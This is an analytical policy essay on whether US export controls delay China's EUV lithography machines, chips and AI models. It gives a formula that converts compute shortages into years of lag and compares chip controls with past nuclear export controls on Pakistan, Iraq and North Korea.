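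An engineer writing as @lithos_graphein, who claims 30 years in the industry, thinks even 2030 is too early for immersion machines. The main evidence in *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) is that Nikon makes immersion machines as good as ASML's and still cannot get them into advanced fabs. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Nikon's customers are free to buy from ASML, whereas Beijing can tell SMIC what to buy.

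The late 2030s seem a reasonable central estimate for Chinese EUV machines. Known designs and experienced engineers should make China faster than ASML was, but weak suppliers should make it slower, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger. AI is the best reason to allow for a date in the early 2030s. For 7 nm immersion machines, the early 2030s look more likely than the mid-2030s, because Aishengna started production after Low and colleagues made their forecast and slightly before the 2027 date they had assumed.

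### Do the controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

Many critics argue that export controls shorten the time they stay effective by encouraging domestic substitutes. The Chinese government has supported Chinese toolmakers heavily since 2014, but until 2021 few Chinese chipmakers wanted their equipment. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell of CSIS argue that the controls changed this by making foreign supply unreliable. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from about 10–15% before the controls tightened to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%.

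Gregory Allen, also of CSIS, had argued in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that China's push for self-sufficiency in chips began before the controls. China was seeking self-sufficiency in 2006 and set its lithography targets in 2015, three years before the first major US chip controls. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate solar cells, even though the United States imposed no controls on the equipment used to make them.

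Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese leaders and companies want self-sufficiency more. In 2019, YMTC assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology from its supply chain because it feared future controls, although no significant ones applied to it yet. But Allen argues that wanting self-sufficiency more doesn't make China able to achieve it. The 2022 controls also stopped Chinese toolmakers from legally buying the American components and advice that had helped them grow.

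The rise in market share since he wrote, in late 2024, supports the critics on chipmaking equipment as a whole, but not on lithography. Chinese companies supplied more than 40% of the etching and deposition equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025 but only 18% of the lithography equipment, most of it for older chips and packaging. If controls were enough to produce substitutes, China ought to have made the most progress on EUV, which it has never been able to buy. It has not, so technical difficulty evidently matters more than controls.

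The controls probably led China to start serious work on EUV earlier. The recruitment drive began in 2019, the year the Dutch government blocked the sale of an EUV machine to SMIC. Huawei took on its central role around 2021, after American restrictions had cut it off from TSMC. If SMIC had been able to buy from ASML, China might not have acted on its 2015 target for some time.

The controls can delay China's use of EUV even if they speed up its toolmaking. Without them, SMIC would have imported EUV machines and, if it had stayed four years behind TSMC, used them to make 5 nm chips in about 2024. If large-scale use instead begins with Chinese machines in 2038, it will come 14 years late, even if China would not have had its own machines until, say, 2043 without the controls. In that case, the United States would lose its leverage five years earlier. The delay to 5 nm chips could be shorter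 than 14 years, because SMIC may be making them without EUV by 2028.

The MATCH Act's proposed ban on selling and servicing immersion machines involves the same trade-off. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), a story in the state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the act would speed up China's own development. ASML expects about 20% of this year's sales to come from China, so it would say this whether or not it were true. But @lithos_graphein makes a similar argument in more detail. As long as Chinese fabs can buy from ASML, they have little use for a worse Chinese machine. If ASML has to withdraw, Chinese engineers will take over about 350 of its machines, along with operating data that ASML now keeps to itself and uses to improve its designs.

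Part of that loss has already happened, since Chinese engineers are taking ASML's machines apart. The act would add new operating data and new pressure on SMIC to make Chinese machines work, so it would probably bring forward China's own immersion machines. It would also cut chip production, because ASML's machines deteriorate within about a year without servicing. If Chinese replacements are not ready until the early 2030s, Chinese fabs could face about five years of reduced production. Nobody has published an estimate of how much sooner the act would make those replacements available.

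## Converting a shortage of chips into a delay for AI models

SMIC makes chips about five years after TSMC made comparable ones, but the best Chinese AI models are only months behind the best American ones. An AI developer can often get the compute it needs by running more of the older chips for longer, which takes more money and electricity. Chinese developers have also trained many of their models on American chips. The compute used for leading models has grown so quickly that even a large shortage amounts to a fairly short delay.

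### The conversion formula

Suppose the leading developers' compute grows fourfold every year, and a Chinese developer has a tenth as much as they do. The leaders had a quarter of their present compute one year ago and a sixteenth two years ago, so the Chinese developer has what they had at some point in between. Logarithms give the exact figure:

Delay in years = ln(compute shortage) / ln(yearly growth of frontier compute)

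The compute shortage is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. The delay in years is the natural logarithm of the shortage divided by the natural logarithm of annual growth in compute. With a tenfold shortage and fourfold annual growth, the delay is 2.30 / 1.39, or about 1.7 years. A follower that copies methods the leader had to discover may need less compute to make an equally good model. If copying cuts the effective shortage from tenfold to 3.3-fold, the delay falls to about 10 months.

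If frontier compute grows fourfold each year, doubling the estimated shortage adds only six months to the delay. The assumed growth rate matters more. A tenfold shortage would mean a delay of 1.7 years at fourfold growth, but 3.3 years if frontier compute only doubled each year.

Fourfold a year is close to the trend for the largest training runs up to 2024, but growth may now be slower. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips in 2023 and that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. If "millions" means two million, the number of chips grows 1.9-fold a year. Chips are also improving. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.5 times as well as its H100, according to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. The B200 came out roughly two years after the H100, so performance improved about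 1.6-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives growth of about threefold a year, assuming training runs don't get longer.

### How short of compute China is

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, a method that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* takes from Epoch AI.

China had 788 exaflops of AI compute in June 2025, according to Chinese industry conference figures reported in *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. An H100 chip performs about a thousandth of an exaflop at the same 16-bit precision, so China's total was equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. By November 2026, one American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had the equivalent of about 1.1 million.

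Estimates of the shortage range from about fivefold to 25-fold, depending on what analysts compare. Tao cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China roughly 15%. Tao also cites a RAND judgement that the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. Colossus 2 is about 14 times as large as Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. The difference is wider still for newly made chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip, and finds that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei.

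The table converts each shortage into years, using three growth rates. The first row is the example of copied methods.

| What is compared | Shortage | Years at threefold growth | Years at fourfold growth | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective shortage after copying | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| All AI compute in each country, 2025 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| High-performance clusters, 2025 | 10 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
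| Horinger and Colossus 2, November 2026 | 14 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| New chips from Huawei and Nvidia, 2026 | 25 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The national totals are probably the best guide to what Chinese developers have been able to use, because they include American chips already in China, though they leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The 25-fold figure is closer to the gap China would eventually face if its developers could get only new Huawei chips, but American developers don't get all of Nvidia's output, because it also sells to other countries.

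### What the formula assumes

The formula gives how long ago the leader had as much compute as the follower has now. The lag will be the same next year only if both sides' compute grows at the same rate, and China's may be growing more slowly. Tao quotes a forecast by the research firm IDC that China's total compute will rise from 1,037 exaflops at the end of 2025 to 2,782 by 2028, or about 39% a year. The forecast looks too low, because Huawei's expected output for 2026 alone would supply half of the three-year increase. But *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports a government target that would mean growth of only 57% a year, if it is measured at the same numerical precision as IDC's figures. The largest training runs can grow faster than a country's total compute for a time, since developers can put a larger share of their chips into one run.

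The formula also assumes that both sides use the same share of their compute to train their best model, that their algorithms and data are equally good, and that compute is the bottleneck. If a Chinese developer is waiting for better training data rather than chips, more chips will not let it finish its model sooner.

Finally, the result measures the delay from export controls only if they caused the whole shortage. American companies spend more on data centres, so China would probably have less compute even without the controls. Suppose that a tenfold shortage would have been twofold without them. The controls then account for a fivefold shortage, which is a delay of 1.2 years if compute grows fourfold a year. The gap between the two countries would be six months longer than that, but the controls did not cause those six months.

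### How far Chinese models trail

Most measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so this is a reasonable proxy for comparing the two countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when the open model's weights were published. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. It scored 337, while the best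 closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks. Edwards and Emberson (2026) used it in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* and found that open-weight models have been an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026. Epoch AI's previous estimate, in October 2025, was three months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

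The same data can also produce a longer lag. The average difference between open and closed models this year was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take about seven months. A new American model raises the difference in points immediately, whereas the lag in time grows by only one day per day. The four-month figure measures how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones, while the seven-month figure is a rough estimate of how long open models will need to match today's closed ones.

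CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a larger gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, putting the model about eight months behind the frontier. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the tests covered cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, and the model did worse on them than DeepSeek's own technical report suggested. In July CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but still behind the American frontier.

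| Source | Models compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 2 at release, 3 a month later |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight and closed models, 2026 | 4 on average |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, by length of task | 4.4 |
| Barry | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average, range 4–14 |
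| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models, public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models, private benchmarks | 8–10 |

The Mozilla figure comes from *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which uses data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a person. Closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can. Since that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, the lag is 5.5 × ln(1.74) / ln(2), or 4.4 months. This is the same calculation as the one for compute, applied to ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, uses a version of Epoch AI's index limited to cybersecurity.

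The choice of benchmark probably explains much of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that the lag is about four months longer on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and can choose which results to publish. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Interconnects).

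China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. That is a difference in performance, not time, and it can shrink because the best models are all nearing the maximum score on a test.

A lag of four to eight months seems a fair summary for late 2026. It could be an underestimate, because American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, though Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

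### Why the models are closer than the chips

Turning the formula round shows how much of the shortage is missing from the models:

Effective shortage = yearly growth ^ gap in years

If compute grows fourfold a year, a seven-month gap corresponds to a 2.2-fold shortage. But national compute totals for 2025 differed by 4.7-fold, and high-performance clusters by as much as tenfold. Chinese developers have therefore done as well as if they had two to five times as much compute as these comparisons indicate. Four factors can explain this, though nobody has measured how much each contributes.

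Chinese companies bought many American chips before the controls tightened, and later bought more that the rules then allowed. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) reports that China legally imported about a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips in 2024. Others arrived illegally. Many of these chips are already counted in the national totals, but they also matter because it is easier to train models on them than on Chinese chips. Epoch AI has described the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

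Chinese companies have also rented compute abroad, which does not appear in any total for China. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much, because they do not publish the figure even if they track it, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and those data centres played a vital role in training Kimi K3. Parekh (2026) reports this in the newsletter *AI*, summarising The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*.

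A third source of help is distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one, which lets a follower benefit from compute that the leader paid for. According to Parekh, DeepSeek researchers estimated internally in October 2026 that the gap with the best American models was three to six months and could widen to nine if distillation became impossible. At fourfold annual growth, the extra three to six months correspond to a factor of 1.4 to 2 in compute. This estimate is the closest to a measurement for any of the four sources, but it is a secondhand report of an informal guess.

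Better algorithms are the remaining explanation. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) use them to criticise hardware controls in general. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024 and trained on Nvidia's H20, which was then legal to sell to China. Tencent used a design that activates only part of the model for each piece of text. It also did much of the arithmetic at lower precision, which can make training up to 2.5 times as fast, and split the model efficiently across many chips. They conclude that a control based on a chip's performance becomes less effective as software gets more out of weaker chips, so the US government has to keep lowering the limit.

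The example supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's subtitle, which calls hardware controls futile. The H20 was an American chip, so Tencent's success shows that the 2023 limit was generous, not that developers can do without advanced hardware. Gupta and his colleagues also compared Hunyuan-Large with other open models, not with the best closed ones. American developers can use the same techniques, including the low-precision number format that Google introduced in 2019. A widely known algorithm makes everyone's chips more productive but does not reduce the shortage.

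The follower's algorithms narrow the gap only if they are better than the leader's, or if the follower saves compute by not repeating the leader's failed experiments. Chinese developers may have done some of both, since a shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to economise. Quoted in The Cipher Brief, the analyst Martijn Rasser calls DeepSeek's engineering "genuinely impressive" but says efficiency and raw compute "aren't substitutes at the frontier". A developer with ten times the chips can also run more experiments to find the next efficient method.

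### Evidence that the shortage matters

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". AI Frontiers reports that he has said several times that access to chips is his greatest challenge. Liang had no weak product to excuse by exaggerating the shortage. He might have exaggerated it to win state support, but it was hardly in Beijing's interest for him to advertise that American controls were working.

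Cottier and Bye estimate that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs are running at Horinger. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. To get this estimate, they measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, estimated from it how much power the computers could use, and assumed that Huawei had filled each building with chips it had sold about four months earlier. Colossus 2 is eight times as large as Horinger would be even at the top of that range. Of the other Chinese sites they examined in depth, only two are likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

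Horinger is also projected to grow slowly. Its capacity rose from the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in the summer of 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects only 141,000 in February 2028, which is growth of about 45% a year. Huawei could exceed this, because the projection counts only buildings already complete or under construction. China's main obstacle is a shortage of good chips rather than of buildings or electricity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) mapped more than a thousand Chinese data centres with over 24 gigawatts of capacity. The United States has 56 gigawatts, or 2.3 times as much, and that ratio is half the ratio for AI compute.

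The most direct evidence of a delay to models concerns Moonshot. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites anonymous sources who say the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. The remote access rule of November 2026 threatens that compute. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to Parekh. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, may not appear until mid-2027.

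A longer interval between releases increases the average lag even if every new model is as close to the frontier as the last. A model falls one day further behind with each day that passes, until its successor arrives, so:

Average lag = lag at release + half the interval between releases

Moonshot's last two flagships were 95 and 64 days behind when their weights came out, or about 80 days on average. The lag then grows until the next release, so the company's average lag is about 5.6 months if it releases a model every six months and 8.6 months if it releases one every twelve. Moonshot's forecast therefore implies about three more months of lag, and more if each new model is also weaker than it would have been. China as a whole would lose less, because other companies release models in between.

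Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but may now do so in the first quarter of 2027 or later. One of The Business Times' sources attributes the delay so far partly to OpenAI's and Anthropic's increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and expects the new compute restrictions to add to it. Those safeguards are private companies' measures, so on this account export controls did not cause all of the delay. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of GLM-5.5's size. It says a new design makes the smaller model perform like much larger ones.

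### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

If Chinese developers could train their best models on Chinese chips, losing American ones would matter much less. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Hart. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models for users and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

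These projects show that Huawei's chips are usable, but not that China has enough of them. An Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, so DeepSeek's 160,000 would be equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, roughly the size of Horinger or 7% of Colossus 2. That would be a large installation for one Chinese company, but it would take more than a tenth of Huawei's expected output for 2026, and every other Chinese developer wants chips too. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds supply, according to Shilov (2026), *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

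### Training one model and serving many users

A country short of chips can still train a very good model by concentrating its chips on one run and waiting longer for the result. But waiting doesn't make up for the shortage when serving users, because each answer takes compute. With a tenth of the chips, a company can give about a tenth as many answers at a time, if its models and chips are equally efficient. The shortage then reduces how much AI people can use, and a delay in months or years is a poor measure of that.

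In early 2025, after its R1 model became popular, DeepSeek restricted access to the service through which other businesses used the model, presumably because it did not have enough chips to meet demand. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud division, suggested that year that a lack of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI in China by limiting supply or raising costs. AI Frontiers, which reports both episodes, also cites media reports that as many as 80% of China's AI chips might be idle, which seems at odds with a shortage. Many of China's medium-sized data centres did not seem stable enough to serve models at scale. State-owned companies often ran their data centres badly, and the controls may have encouraged them to buy chips for political reasons. By September 2026, when Huawei was postponing exports, usable chips were evidently scarce.

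Chinese AI has reached many people despite the shortage. Everlyn and colleagues report that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users. According to Parekh, Chinese models also led global usage this year on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. But usage on OpenRouter isn't good evidence of Chinese computing capacity, because anyone abroad can run an open-weight Chinese model on Nvidia chips. The number of users is also a poor guide to how much compute each gets, since a chatbot that gives short answers needs far less than an agent that works on a program for hours.

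Serving capacity can affect the next model too. Developers use AI agents to write code and run experiments, and they run models at scale to generate training data. Both uses take compute away from the main training run or from paying customers. A developer could therefore match its rivals' models for a while and then fall behind because it can't run enough copies of its own models.

### The arguments for and against the controls

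Supporters of the controls can argue that Chinese developers have kept up by using American chips and American models' answers, and that both are becoming harder to get. As old Nvidia chips wear out, China's effective shortage should grow from the twofold gap that its models now suggest towards the gap in new chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia would produce about 100 times as much compute as Huawei, which amounts to a delay of 3.3 years if compute grows fourfold a year. Foreign memory, or chips that use slower memory, would shorten that delay.

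The controls also limit how much China could gain from buying American chips again. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that if the United States had sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would have gained more AI compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. This fits Epoch AI's estimates well, since three million H200s have more than three times the compute of all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. CFR overstates the gap when it adds that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. If Huawei makes about 4% as much compute as Nvidia, a hundredfold increase would bring it to about four times Nvidia's current output.

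Critics can reply that this widening is still a forecast. Four years after the first broad controls, the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the controls had badly hurt China's chip industry but had "not seriously slowed" improvements in its models. Chips may not even be the main cause of the gap. Amazon can buy as many American chips as it can afford, yet its open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in December 2026, almost three times Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release. If talent, data and priorities can leave an American company six months behind, they could account for much of China's lag too.

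The critics have the stronger argument about the quality of the best model so far. If American developers would have led anyway, the controls have delayed the best Chinese models by less than the whole gap, so by between zero and eight months. The delay could be longer only if China would have been ahead without the controls, and no Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since at least 2023. Supporters have better evidence on quantity, because China has far less compute to run its models, in large part because of the ban on EUV machines and the controls on memory.

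The next year should be a better test of the formula than the last four, because Chinese developers are losing access to rented chips and distillation at about the same time. If Kimi K4 and GLM-5.5 arrive on the later dates and are nine months or more behind the frontier, rented chips and distillation had been offsetting much of the chip shortage. If they stay within about four months, the formula omits something important, most likely better algorithms.

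## Putting the nuclear and chip estimates on one scale

The ban on EUV machines may delay China's large-scale use of that technology by 14 years, yet all the chip controls together have delayed the best Chinese AI models by eight months at most. Both figures can be right because they measure delays at different stages of production. Nuclear estimates also vary by stage, so a fair comparison matches centrifuges with lithography machines, enriched uranium with chips, and bombs with AI models.

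### The estimates side by side

A two-year delay means more to a project that would have taken four years than to one that would have taken twenty. The table therefore also gives each delay as a share:

Share = delay / time needed to reach the milestone without controls

Pakistan, for example, had enough uranium for a bomb eight to ten years after its enrichment project began. If controls account for two of eight years, the project would have taken six without them, so they lengthened it by 33%. If they account for one of ten, they lengthened it by 11%.

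| Who lacked what | Milestone | Delay to machine (years) | Delay to material or chips (years) | Delay to bomb or AI model (years) | Share | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union: uranium ore | First test | – | – | 0–2, probably under 1 | 0–100%, probably under 33% | Low to moderate |
| Pakistan: centrifuge parts, inverters | Uranium for one bomb | – | 1–2 | – | 11–33% | Moderate |
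| Iraq: centrifuge parts, machine tools | Small arsenal | – | – | 0–6, probably near the low end | 0–75% | Low |
| Iran: special steel, carbon fibre | Second-generation centrifuges | 0–3 | – | – | 0–300% | Low |
| North Korea: centrifuge parts | Home-made centrifuges | 0–6 | – | – | Unknown | Low |
| North Korea: centrifuge parts | First bomb | – | – | 0 | 0% | High |
| Typical successful programme begun after 1970 | First bomb | – | – | 1–3 | 6–31% | Low |
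| China: EUV machines | Large-scale use of EUV | About 14 | – | – | 280% | Low |
| China: EUV machines | First 7 nm chips | – | 0–1 | – | 0–33% | Low to moderate |
| China: EUV machines | First 5 nm chips | – | Up to 4 | – | Up to 80% | Low |
| China: AI chips, memory, chipmaking machines | Today's best Chinese AI model | – | – | 0–0.7 | 0–19% | Moderate |

A dash means there is no separate estimate for that stage. The EUV rows start from 2019, when SMIC began making 14 nm chips. The AI model row starts from the first broad controls in October 2022, 50 months ago. If the controls delayed Chinese developers by eight months, the developers would have needed 42 months without them. Libya has no row because it gave up its programme before reaching any milestone.

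All but the Pakistani figure come from comparing dates, and most of the ranges include zero.

Some familiar numbers don't belong in the table. The Substrate's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts Chinese processor manufacturing three to five years behind TSMC, and the memory maker CXMT three to four years behind the leaders. These figures look like the longer nuclear delays, but they measure how far China trails the leading chipmakers, not how long export controls have delayed it.

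### Why delays shrink along the chain

Most of the longest delays affect machines. For China, the delay falls from 14 years for EUV machines to at most four for 5 nm chips and less than one for AI models, because companies worked around the shortage at each stage. SMIC prints fine lines in several steps. AI developers bought or rented American chips and trained their models on answers from American models. North Korea may have needed six years to replace its foreign centrifuge parts, but this did not delay its first bomb, which used plutonium.

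The Chinese estimates also cover different periods. If SMIC would have been using EUV machines since 2024 without export controls, only about two years of the estimated 14-year delay have passed, and the other twelve are a forecast. The estimate for AI models is of the delay today, four years after the broad controls began. Many nuclear weapons programmes ran for more than a decade, so their delays had longer to build up.

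The shares allow for this difference. Controls added at most 19% to the time Chinese AI developers needed, compared with 11–33% for Pakistan and 6–31% for a typical nuclear programme. These ranges overlap, so there is no good evidence that one kind of control slows development more than the other. The shares also depend on the start date, and counting from 1972, when Bhutto asked for a bomb, would lower Pakistan's to 8–20%.

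### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

Horowitz and Kahn, who study military technology, observe in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not. They think AI is more like aircraft carriers or electricity, whose value depends on how well they perform.

A nuclear delay ends when the country gets its bomb. By the 1990s, it hardly mattered whether Pakistan had lost two years in the 1980s. An AI developer's delay recurs with every new model for as long as the chip shortage lasts, because the leader has advanced by the time the developer reaches last year's frontier.

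This makes chip controls harder to maintain, since they have to work year after year, but also harder for the target country to prepare for. Iraq bought centrifuge components early because it expected suppliers to tighten their controls. The newest AI chips are difficult to stockpile because each generation is out of date within years or even months (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). China did stockpile high-bandwidth memory, but analysts expected most of it to be gone within about a year.

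AI may still have a similar threshold. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might give whoever builds it first a lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. If the threshold exists, delaying a country from reaching it matters much as delaying its first bomb does.

### One bomb and many chips

The largest effect of the chip controls is probably that Chinese companies can run far fewer copies of their models than American companies can, and a table of delays in years leaves this out.

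Quantity matters for nuclear weapons too, though less. *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, suggests that without controls South Africa could have built dozens of bombs instead of six. South Africa might then have been more reluctant to give them up. Controls that limited an arsenal could be useful even if they did not delay the first weapon.

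According to the same study, leaky controls still limit how much a buyer can get, because a buyer on the black market has to find an unscrupulous seller, who may not be able to supply enough. Spare parts and technical help may be unavailable, and the buyer may have to use a more expensive way of making the product.

Much of this applies to China, which has to use a slower method to make advanced chips and depends on ASML to maintain its machines. But Huawei got millions of processor dies from TSMC through an intermediary, which shows that a black-market purchase can be very large when the product is small and already mass-produced.

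### One supplier and many

The small number of possible sellers helps explain why the EUV delay is so long. According to Belfield, each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Pakistan and Iraq could try another European company when one refused, but China can ask only ASML for EUV machines.

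A supplier's monopoly delays the buyer only if governments use it to restrict sales. ASML also has 98.7% of the market for immersion machines, as Low and colleagues note, yet Chinese companies bought about 90 of them in 2024 because most of the sales were legal.

### The buyer's industry

China has the engineers, factories and state money to replace foreign equipment far more easily than most countries in the nuclear cases could. The nuclear evidence suggests that this should shorten delays. Union Carbide expected industrial countries to finish sooner than non-industrial ones, and the Soviet Union, the strongest industrial power among the nuclear cases, probably lost less than a year to the uranium monopoly.

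The EUV delay is long despite China's large industrial base because the machine is so hard to make. A country with Pakistan's industry in 1980 would probably never have managed to build one. None of the nuclear cases involves quite the same situation, in which a large industrial power cannot yet make a machine that only one company sells, so they are a poor guide to how long the EUV ban will delay China.

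### The case for the nuclear analogy

Belfield compares training an AI model to enriching uranium. Both depend on an input that is expensive and hard to make, which governments can therefore regulate. He proposes an international AI agency that would set safety rules, and a treaty under which members would sell advanced chips only to countries that followed those rules.

Such a treaty would need few members, because the important companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would also leave most of the chip trade alone. Belfield and his co-authors estimated in an earlier study that the most advanced AI chips were about one in 400,000 of all chips.

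He acknowledges that his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if more compute stopped producing better models, or if developers found ways to need much less of it. He also wrote in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling to be fairly small. Huawei's purchase of TSMC dies makes that look too optimistic.

Another version of the analogy is about terrorists rather than China. The great powers have a common interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, just as they do with fissile material. They could track shipments of advanced chips, build location checks into the chips and protect the weights of powerful models from theft. This version needs no estimate in years, because a terrorist group cannot build its own chip industry. But it could still steal a model or download one that a developer has published.

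RAND researchers think a structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that could cause serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor. Training a frontier model relies on such assets, but a published model can run on far less hardware.

### The case against it

Horowitz and Kahn reply that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. They think a few companies' control over chips is temporary, because Chinese companies can learn to make the chips they cannot buy, and smugglers bring in advanced chips in the meantime. Software is even harder to control, since anyone can copy a trained model or a better algorithm.

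Part of this contrast is overstated. The uranium monopoly of 1945 did not keep the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and nearly any state can now make a basic centrifuge, according to Kemp. Governments have therefore had less control over nuclear material than Horowitz and Kahn imply. They also have more control over EUV machines than they ever had over centrifuges. Horowitz and Kahn's objection is much stronger for trained models, because no government can recall a model once a company has published it.

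AI's many uses also make the comparison difficult. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), AI and nuclear weapons both need scarce physical inputs, but the important similarities end there because AI has no equivalent of the sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes. That line has never been so sharp, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material. Still, inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, whereas they have no comparable test for whether a data centre is being used for civilian or military purposes.

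Afina and Lewis (2023) say in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that comparing AI to nuclear technology distorts the debate about regulation. Horowitz and Kahn would rather copy bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. They object mainly to treating export controls as a way to stop AI from spreading. They accept that controls give a government time before others catch up, and say the question is then how to use that time.

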